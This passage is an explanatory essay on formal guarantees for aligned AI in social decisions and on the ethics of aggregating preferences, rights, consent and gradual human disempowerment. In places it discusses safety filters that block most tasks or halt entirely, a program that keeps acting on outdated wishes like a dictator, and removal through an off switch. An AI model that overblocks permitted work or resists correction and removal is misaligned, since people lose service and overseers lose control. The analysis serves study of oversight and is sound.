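No real agent could meet this definition exactly, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a probably approximately aligned policy. From any state, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its value must be within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value:

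$$\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s) \ge \max_{\pi'} \mathcal{W}^{\pi'}(s) - \varepsilon .$$

A tolerance of 1 is one tenth of the scale from 0 to 10. It would allow everyone's utility to be 0.1 lower than necessary at every step forever, or to be 0 instead of 1 at the first step.

### Searching through possible futures

To prove that such policies can exist, Berdoz and Wattenhofer adapt a planning algorithm by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng. The original assumes that the planner knows the true probabilities and rewards. The new version uses an approximate world model, $\hat{p}$, and a sample of people called assessors:

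1. For each available action, draw $K$ possible next states from the world model.
2. Ask $n$ randomly chosen assessors how satisfied they would be in each of those states. Combine their ratings with $W_q$ and average the results. This gives the action's estimated reward, $\hat{r}$.
3. Draw another $C$ possible next states, and repeat the process from each of them until the search is $H$ steps deep.
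4. Work backwards from the deepest step, giving each state the value of its best action, and take the action with the highest value.

In symbols, the estimated value of an action with $h$ steps left to search is

$$\hat{Q}^h(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \gamma \, \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \max_{a'} \hat{Q}^{h-1}(s_j, a') .$$

The computation needed doesn't depend on the number of possible states, which is why the paper calls the policy "computable", but it grows exponentially with the depth of the search. With two actions, a tolerance of 1, a 5% risk of failure and a perfect world model, the paper's formulas require a search 64 steps deep, with about 740 million sampled states for each reward and 60 billion for each further branching. The deepest level contains about $10^{698}$ states, compared with roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. The proof therefore shows that a suitable policy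 exists, but not that anyone could run it, and the paper leaves efficient versions to later work.

### How accurate the world model must be

The theorem measures the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the true probabilities with the predicted ones:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \ln \frac{p(s')}{\hat{p}(s')} .$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. For every state and action, the error must satisfy

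$$D_{KL} < \frac{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^6}{8\,(U_{max}-U_{min})^2} .$$

With utilities from 0 to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, the limit is $10^{-6}/8$, or $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this means the model's probability for any event must be within 0.025 percentage points of the true probability. If a tax rise has a 50% chance of causing a recession, the model's estimate must be between 49.975% and 50.025%.

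The limit is strict because small errors grow at three stages. A wrong probability affects the next step and everything that follows, which is worth up to 10 times as much. The planner repeats the error at each step of its search, for another factor of about 10. It then acts on slightly wrong values at every real step, for a third factor of about 10. The limit depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks.

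| Discount factor | Tolerance, as a share of the range | Largest allowed divergence | Largest error in any probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | $7.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.6 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 50% | $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.125 points |
| 0.9 | 10% | $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.025 points |
| 0.99 | 10% | $1.25 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.00025 points |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a different proof can relax it. The third factor of 10 is appropriate for sampling errors, which are new at every step, but the model makes the same errors each time. Comparing the value of each whole plan in the real society and in the modelled one removes that factor, and a factor of two elsewhere in the proof can also be removed. The limit then rises 400-fold, to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, or an error of half a percentage point in any probability. That is a big improvement, but economic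 forecasts are still far less accurate than this.

Checking the model is as hard as building it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that nobody can measure its error exactly without knowing the true probabilities, and suggest using a cautious estimate, but even that would take a great deal of data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that each independent observation adds, on average, evidence against a wrong model equal to that model's divergence from the truth. Starting from even odds, it would take about 24 million observations to favour the truth by 20 to 1 over a model with an error of $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. A charity that makes one delivery a week would need 460,000 years to collect them. Under the relaxed limit, it would need about 60,000 observations, or 1,150 years. Many similar charities could pool their records, but there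 are few countries, and they differ in ways that matter for taxes.

### How many people to ask

Under the utilitarian rule, a sample of about 740 people is enough to estimate the average rating of one future to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, however large the population is. Rules that give more weight to the badly off need much larger samples, because a few people can change the result. The table applies the paper's bounds to the same task in a very large population, with utilities between 0.01 and 1.

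| Rule | People to ask |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian ($q = 1$) | About 720 |
| Nash welfare ($q = 0$) | About 17,000 |
| Power mean with $q = -1$ | About 29 million |
| Maximin | 95% of the population |

Maximin does so badly because the worst-off person may be unique. A random sample of 1,000 from a million people misses that person 99.9% of the time. Even if 100 people are equally badly off, the sample misses all of them about 90% of the time. The theorem therefore excludes maximin. In practice, though, a government can look for the worst-off in hospitals, prisons and shelters instead of sampling at random, and the food charity can check which families have missed the most meals.

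The planner needs much larger samples than a poll, because its estimates must be accurate to about 0.001 in every state it examines. Under the utilitarian rule, it is enough to ask

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + N/(2K)}$$

people out of a population of $N$. As $N$ grows, this levels off at $2K$. In the example with a perfect model, $2K$ is about 1.5 billion, more than the population of any country. In a country of 70 million, the planner would have to ask about 67 million people. Each of them would have to rate 740 million futures just to estimate the first reward for one action, which at one a second would take more than 23 years without a break.

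### Blocking actions that nothing could repair

Berdoz and Wattenhofer conclude that such policies are unlikely to serve as a primary tool for social decisions. Their second proposal lets another agent choose, even one whose workings are unknown, and blocks that agent's most dangerous actions. A policy is safe if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action it might take leads to a state from which the best possible policy could still achieve an expected welfare of at least $\omega$.

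In the charity example, the best policy is worth 140 while the far pantry is open and 120 once it has shut for good. If the charity sets $\omega$ at 130, a safe program may not skip the far pantry, even though a near delivery scores one point more this week. The program allows only actions that pass the test

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \ge \gamma\omega + U_{max} + \alpha .$$

The estimate $\hat{Q}$ includes the coming step's welfare, which doesn't count towards safety, so the test adds $U_{max}$, the most welfare one step could bring, to the threshold. The term $\alpha$ allows for errors in the model and the samples. With no errors and a maximum of 15 points a week, the threshold is 0.9 × 130 + 15 = 132. The far delivery passes with 140, and the near one fails with 123.

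The program then rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions so that they add up to one. Suppose the agent would choose A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and the test blocks C. Dividing by 0.8, the total probability of the allowed actions, gives A 62.5% and B 37.5%. (The formula in the paper mistakenly divides by the probability of the blocked actions, 0.2, which would give 250% and 150%.)

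Safety in this sense is weaker than it sounds. It applies to the average over possible next states, so on the scale from 0 to 10, with $\omega$ at 5, an action with a 60% chance of leading to a perfect society and a 40% chance of ruin would pass. It also requires only that some policy could repair the damage, not that the agent follows that policy. An agent could therefore leave people badly off for years, as long as recovery remained possible. The risk $\delta$ also applies to each decision separately. With a 5% risk every week, the chance of at least one unsafe decision in a year is 93% if the risks are independent. Making $\delta$ a thousand times smaller would fix this last problem and add less than 1% to the samples that the planning algorithm needs.

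Errors in the model make the filter block more actions. With $\omega$ at 5, the filter can't approve anything once the divergence exceeds about 0.001, or roughly two percentage points in any probability. This limit is far looser than the one for near-optimal policies, but the search is still impossible. With a perfect model, two actions, 20 steps and a million samples at each stage, the filter would examine about $10^{120}$ states and approve only actions with an estimated value above 8.

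If no action passes, the agent stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that society is then probably not in a destructive state, but this doesn't follow, because earlier actions were safe only on average and bad luck may already have put society in one. Suppose a flood permanently shuts the far pantry. No policy can reach 130, so the program approves nothing, and Ana's pantry goes without food too. A designer would need a default for such cases, and that default would need its own safety check.

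Experiments with simpler filters show that caution can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether an agent doing physical tasks will reach an unsafe state, such as leaving a stove on unattended. In one configuration, the monitor cut unsafe outcomes from 41% to 3%, but task completion also fell from 59% to 10%. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and now long-outdated model, and a more capable agent might safely finish more tasks.

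### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee assumes that people's preferences never change, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer say it isn't clear how to model preferences that do. Making preferences part of the state, as in a social choice MDP, would again give the agent an incentive to change them. The guarantee also assumes a fixed population. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the agent gives noticeable weight to the next two decades, when many people not yet born will be paying the taxes it sets. None of those people can be assessors now.

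The assessors also have to judge complete descriptions of society, which nobody could read. In practice they would rate summaries, and whoever writes the summaries would influence the ratings. Asking more people doesn't remove an error that they all share. Suppose the wording makes one future look 0.05 better than people would really find it and another 0.05 worse. The agent might then choose the first when the second is 0.1 better at every step. The long-run loss would be 0.1 × 10 = 1, the whole tolerance, even with a perfect world model.

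Bengio and colleagues offer a way to limit harm without knowing which theory is true. Their system keeps many theories and updates their probabilities as data arrive. For each proposed action, it multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm that the theory predicts, and takes its estimate from the theory with the largest product. Suppose one theory has a probability of 80% and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while another has a probability of 20% and predicts 10%. The products are 0.008 and 0.02, so the system uses 10%, whereas a weighted average would give 2.8%. With enough independent data, the true risk is no higher than this estimate. But the result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, which is a lot to assume for a national economy.

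### Work since 2024

Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe their results as the first formal guarantees for AI alignment in social decisions. As of April 2026, Berdoz's list of publications included no direct sequel, but other researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies how to maximise total welfare when people have different discount factors. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures welfare over a whole history instead of step by step, so its program must also track each person's running total.

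Two other papers prove limits on certification. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that every method of certifying agents fails to certify some safe agent. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case once cases become complex enough. Neither result rules out the safe policy, which checks the predicted effects of each action without analysing the agent and already allows for some harmless actions being blocked.

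The world model remains the main obstacle. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), a model can be certified only for the changes of state that can be checked in a trusted testbed, and no testbed can reproduce a national economy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful, and proposes agents that refine their models and measure their errors as they act. That would suit a warehouse better than a government, because a government would be making real decisions while its model was still poor. Even an accurate model isn't enough, as Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*, because a system can also make errors when it observes the world, evaluates plans or carries them out.

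*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) proposes simulating how a policy behaves across many possible circumstances, both before deployment and whenever the system chooses an action. It rejects certifying models at all. Simulation is more practical, and the paper doesn't claim that it guarantees safety. But the simulations also need a model of society, so errors in that model affect the results.

The British programme Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in physical systems such as energy grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it has since dropped a planned call for such applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, its director Ammann writes that work on macroeconomic and similar models may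 have to verify consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of the economy contains no contradictions, but it can still be wrong about the chance of a recession. Ammann also lists how to combine stakeholders' preferences into a specification as an open problem. The theorem about aligned policies already has a proof, so better tools for writing proofs won't remove these obstacles. We still lack evidence that the theorem's conditions hold for any real society.

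Smaller systems may not need such a general theorem. It has to cover every possible society, so it demands accuracy everywhere, while a particular decision may depend on one rough fact. In the charity example, let $p$ be the chance that the far pantry shuts after a missed week. Always sending the load near is then worth

$$\frac{15 + 108p}{0.1 + 0.9p} ,$$

which is less than 140 whenever $p$ is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. If everyone's utilities are right, the charity only has to know which side of that line it is on. Three closures among ten similar pantries that missed a week would be good evidence, since that many would happen less than 2% of the time if $p$ were 1/18 or lower. A tax rate may depend on dozens of such quantities, and no government has ten similar countries to compare.

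## Should the system maximise aggregated preferences at all?

Many philosophers and some AI researchers doubt that combined preferences are a good objective for a system that makes decisions for other people. A proof of alignment would not resolve that doubt, because it would show only that the system maximises the objective its designers wrote down.

### The case for maximising

In a sum with equal weights, a point of Ben's utility counts as much as a point of the charity director's, and nobody gets extra weight for being articulate or easy to reach. People who allocate by hand can favour some recipients without meaning to, as the dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue did.

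A written objective also makes trade-offs visible. If the charity's program treats one family's missed delivery as equal to 40 minutes of driving, Carla can read that figure and argue for 30. A dispatcher who makes the same trade by habit may not know the figure. Designers also don't have to maximise the plain sum. They can add welfare floors, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did.

The best argument for maximising aggregated preferences is that no default is neutral. Even if the charity refuses to combine preferences, it still has to send the van somewhere, and some people's wishes will prevail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about chatbots trained on pooled feedback, which already follow an aggregation rule whether or not anyone chose it. This is a good reason to state the rule openly, but a weaker reason to choose a maximising rule, since the charity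 could publish a rota just as openly.

### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are evidence of what matters to people, and that designers have mistakenly treated them as the goal. People construct their preferences from values and reasons. If Ana takes a smaller food box so that families with babies can have more, a program that records only her choice will wrongly infer that she isn't very hungry.

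Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a company that asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, so adding up the answers favours building it. But the same users might say no if asked whether a chatbot ought to do this, given the law and the interests of writers. Judgements of harm raise a similar problem. If most judges fail to notice that an image demeans some group, the majority will label it harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people whom the image could hurt, partly because they tend to know more about its effects.

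Utility functions also can't represent some ordinary states of mind. Suppose Ana can't say whether she would rather have her pantry open on Sundays or get fresh vegetables. Adding one onion to the vegetables doesn't help her decide, though it would if she were exactly indifferent. A utility function can't describe Ana because it has to give the two options either equal numbers, which would mean she is indifferent, or different numbers, which would mean she prefers one.

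The usual technical argument for aggregation relies on Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that everyone's preferences follow expected utility theory and that the system's must too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues weaken this argument by rejecting both assumptions. They argue that a rational agent may leave some options unranked, so designers are free to build systems that do the same.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights with a separate thought experiment, in which someone chooses for society as if they had an equal chance of becoming any of its members. Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, but he gave his choosers no probabilities and concluded that they would protect the worst-off. Since the two versions lead to different rules, we need a moral argument beyond the thought experiment itself to decide how to compare one person's gain with another's.

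Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could or would build a system to maximise humanity's combined preferences. Such a system would have to infer everyone's wishes and plan production around them, a task at which central planners have failed. Every developer able to build one also answers to investors or a government, whose interests are narrower.

Their alternative is to align each system with norms for its role, negotiated among the people it affects. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, whatever its passengers prefer. People with different values can accept the same norm for different reasons. Suppose the charity adopts a rule that no pantry may go three weeks in a row without a load. Ben might accept it because he fears hunger, and Carla because it makes her routes predictable.

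If no agreement is possible, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest working out what the parties would have agreed to, or letting each run a separate system where this does little harm to others. They acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when one party's system greatly harms the others.

Norms narrow the choice but can leave much of it open. In the earlier example, six families use the near pantry and four use the far one, with one delivery a week for ten weeks. The three-week rule permits 178 of the 1,024 possible schedules, which give the near pantry between three and seven deliveries. Among these, the utilitarian rule favours seven near deliveries, Nash welfare six and maximin five, so the families still need a way to choose. Working out a hypothetical agreement doesn't avoid this, because a standard way to predict the bargain is to maximise Nash welfare, which is itself an aggregation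 rule.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the better argument against treating survey answers as the goal. They still allow aggregation as a procedure, and recommend choosing whichever procedure best serves the standards people care about.

### Rights and the liberal paradox

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that respect for individual choice can conflict with even the weak Pareto principle. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. Prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. The numbers below are invented to fit these rankings.

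| | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Lewd | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Sum | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it, and that choice is Prude's own business, so "nobody" should beat "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that choice is Lewd's business, so "Lewd" should beat "nobody". But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" beats "Lewd". Every option loses to another, which leaves the group with nothing to choose.

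Sen's theorem generalises this. No rule can work for every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one private choice each. The proof doesn't rely on independence of irrelevant alternatives or a transitive group ranking, so the usual ways around Arrow's theorem don't help.

A utilitarian program would make Prude read the book, for a total utility of 15. If both did as they liked, Lewd would read it, for a total of 5. Excluding external preferences, as Dworkin proposes, would remove the conflict, but it would also exclude kinder wishes about other people. Another reply is to let people trade their rights away. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd leaves it alone, and both would prefer that to Lewd reading it. But someone would have to watch Prude to make sure he was reading.

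*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It concludes that no democratic training process can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person in every case, so no single model can suit everyone. Mishra proposes that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups.

The theorem is sound, but the paper's example doesn't produce a contradiction. It has three possible answers to whether a political party is fascist: "fascist", "not fascist" and "complicated". Person A ranks "complicated" first, then "fascist", then "not fascist". Person B ranks "not fascist" first, then "complicated", then "fascist". Both prefer "complicated" to "fascist", and B gets to decide between "not fascist" and "complicated", so "not fascist" wins without violating anyone's right or any unanimous preference.

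Separate models are still a sensible answer when people want different things from a chatbot, and the case for them doesn't depend on the theorem. Person A could have a model that stays neutral and person B one that doesn't.

For systems that people have to share, Korinek and Balwit would rely on rights that nearly everyone accepts. Their examples are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Europe's data protection law, which added rights such as the right to be forgotten. A system could maximise welfare within the limits these rights set.

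Writing rights into a program is harder than listing them. Suppose a kidney program could save five patients by having one healthy person killed for their organs. If its designers give a killing a penalty worth three lives, the program will still choose it. A penalty of 100 lives would prevent this killing, but the program would still choose to kill one person if that saved enough others. A strict ban would rule out killing however many people it saved, but the designers would have to decide how the ban applies to risk. Every trip the charity's van makes carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, so a ban on any chance of death would stop the charity from using the van. Somebody has to choose a tolerable risk, which again means weighing one person's interests against another's. Gabriel adds that training methods designed to satisfy constraints tend to do so only approximately.

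Gabriel also observes that rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance about what to aim for, while rights to goods such as food give more guidance but have less support. Even if Ana and Ben both have a right to food, that doesn't settle who gets this week's only load. Rights rule out some policies absolutely, which adding up preferences can't do, but the system still needs a rule for sharing scarce goods.

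### Good results do not confer authority

Suppose the director quietly installs a program that respects everyone's rights and allocates food better than any committee would. Many families would still object that nobody had asked them. Gabriel distinguishes principles that someone can justify from principles that people have actively endorsed, and argues that a democratic process can make principles binding in a way that a good argument alone can't. Endorsement may not matter much for weak systems, but it may be necessary for systems that make decisions for a whole country. Gabriel discusses a proposal to delegate low-level rules to the AI while requiring stronger endorsement for its fundamental goals.

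Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfect altruist who runs a system according to what society wants. If society's wishes change and the altruist keeps acting on the old ones, the altruist has become a dictator. A democratic process would correct the error.

A system that decides every week needs approval more than once. If 2% of the charity's families leave each month and new ones replace them, fewer than half of the families three years later will have taken part in the original vote. The charity could hold a new vote every year and end the program unless a majority renews it. Even that vote would be imperfect evidence of consent, because the program may by then have changed what families expect.

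Explanations have to give people something they can dispute. When a program plans ahead, it often chooses this week's delivery because of a forecast about later weeks. Ben learns nothing from hearing that the near pantry scored higher. It would help him to know that the program estimated a 4% chance of his pantry closing after a missed week, and would have sent the load to his pantry if the estimate had been above 5.6%. He could then dispute the estimate if, for example, he knew that the manager was about to quit.

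How an appeal should work depends on whether anyone can undo the decision. The charity can send Ben's pantry an extra load next week. A kidney patient who wins an appeal two days later can't have the organ, so patients must be able to check their records and challenge the rule beforehand. A successful appeal should also correct the rule. Otherwise the program will repeat the mistake with the next similar patient, who may not know to appeal.

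To be able to remove the program, the charity needs an off switch, someone independent of the director with the authority to use it, and adequate records and staff to take over the work. The families must also be able to remove the program for reasons that its utilities leave out. If they would rather run deliveries themselves, a higher predicted score for keeping the program is not a good enough reason to keep it.

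A defender of maximising can fairly reply that human institutions often fail these tests too. Few people have consented to a tax code, and the dispatchers gave pantries no reasons. A parliament could pass an ordinary law adopting a welfare-maximising program, with an expiry date and an independent tribunal. That would answer most of the objection, which is about how the system gets and keeps its power rather than what it maximises. But the system would then have to accept a lower-scoring result whenever the public or the tribunal insisted on one.

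### Can people take the decisions back?

A right to remove a system is worth little once people can no longer use it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies could lose that ability without any AI system malfunctioning or seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, and partly because states and firms have always needed people to work, pay taxes, enforce laws and fight. A government that treats people badly enough loses their cooperation. If AI systems do most of this work, states and firms will need that cooperation less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them. Competition would speed up the change, because firms and countries that kept people in charge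 would fall behind those that didn't.

If a dispatcher sends vans on dangerous routes, a driver such as Carla will soon object and can refuse to drive. This is a small-scale check on the dispatcher, and automated vans would remove it, even if the charity bought them for good reasons.

Kulveit and colleagues expect several human abilities to decline together. People could no longer judge decisions, because reviewing one AI system's work might require another. They would find it harder to organise, because a state with advanced surveillance could predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue while voters gradually lost control of the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered once they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and say that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent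 this.

Critics doubt that this will happen, and that all of it would be bad if it did. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That doesn't answer the worry that voting may lose its effect.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the stronger criticism that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the decline but leaves out feedback that would slow it. People who see their influence shrinking tend to organise, and the resulting conflict could redirect or reverse the adoption of AI. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. But opposition works best early, while strikes and protests can still hurt the other side.

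Other critics defend delegation. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase their effective control over what happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) holds that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, says that deferring to a model is not in itself a problem.

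These points are compatible with the original warning if the delegation is reversible. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so temporary delegation or dependence doesn't qualify.

The charity can plan deliveries by hand for one week a year to test whether its staff could still take the work back. If nobody remembers which pantries have freezers, they can't, even if they have a contractual right to. A few deliveries will be worse that week, and a program that maximised this year's welfare would count that as a pure loss.

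### Who keeps the final say?

The main alternatives to a maximising system differ in who makes the last decision.

| Approach | Who has the final say | Main difficulty when decisions repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation aided by AI | The people deliberating | Too slow for frequent or urgent cases |
| Collective input during development | The voters, if the developer is bound by the results | Control may lapse once the system is running |
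| Many local or personal systems | Each person or community | One system's choices can harm other people |
| Advice without authority | An official | The official may approve everything |

The best-tested example of the first is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts statements that the group might share, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to pick one. The members then criticise the statement, and the model revises it.

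*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that the trials' 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but not significantly different in how well they included the minority's. Disagreement shrank in the mediated discussions but not in the unmediated ones. A citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the country's population gave similar results.

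This is good evidence that software can help people write a shared statement. It is much weaker evidence about governing, since people can like a statement without committing to a budget. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that few studies have measured whether such tools work. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. This kind of deliberation also still uses aggregation, because the machine applies a voting rule, though people can reject the result.

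Bachmann and colleagues, who want collective decisions throughout development, would require separate permission for each use of a general-purpose system, so approval to answer questions about benefits wouldn't cover awarding them. They also suggest checking whether public input does any good, for example by running the system with and without a person's stated preferences and counting how often taking part leaves that person worse off. The framework hasn't been trialled yet, and it doesn't cover monitoring after release, which is a serious omission for a program that will make decisions every week for years.

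Local and personal systems avoid many disputes. Each pantry could have a program that follows its own users' wishes about what to stock, and nobody would need to compare Ana's taste for rice with Ben's. The difficulty comes when the systems affect one another. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the disempowerment paper argues that even perfectly aligned personal representatives might fail to solve collective problems. For example, rival states with brilliant AI diplomats might still be unable to end an arms race. The co-author is unsure, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

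If a program only gives advice, a person remains responsible for the decision. WeBuildAI's designers intended this when they had their program list recommendations for a dispatcher. This arrangement suits decisions that are rare enough for that person to examine properly. For frequent decisions, the charity could let the program handle routine loads and require a dispatcher to decide whenever a pantry is about to miss a second week.

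### Decisions that cannot be split up

Dividing up authority doesn't help with decisions that have a single result everybody must live with. A kidney goes to one patient. A country needs one set of tax rates and one limit on air pollution. The company behind a shared AI model has to set the model's default behaviour, including what it refuses to do for anyone, and people with personal systems need common rules for what those systems may do to others. If nobody chooses a rule for aggregating preferences, the status quo or whoever acts first determines the outcome.

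Rights and negotiated norms can rule out the worst options, and a group can deliberate about those that remain. It still needs a rule for choosing among them if it can't agree. In kidney allocation, the group has to settle that rule before an organ arrives.
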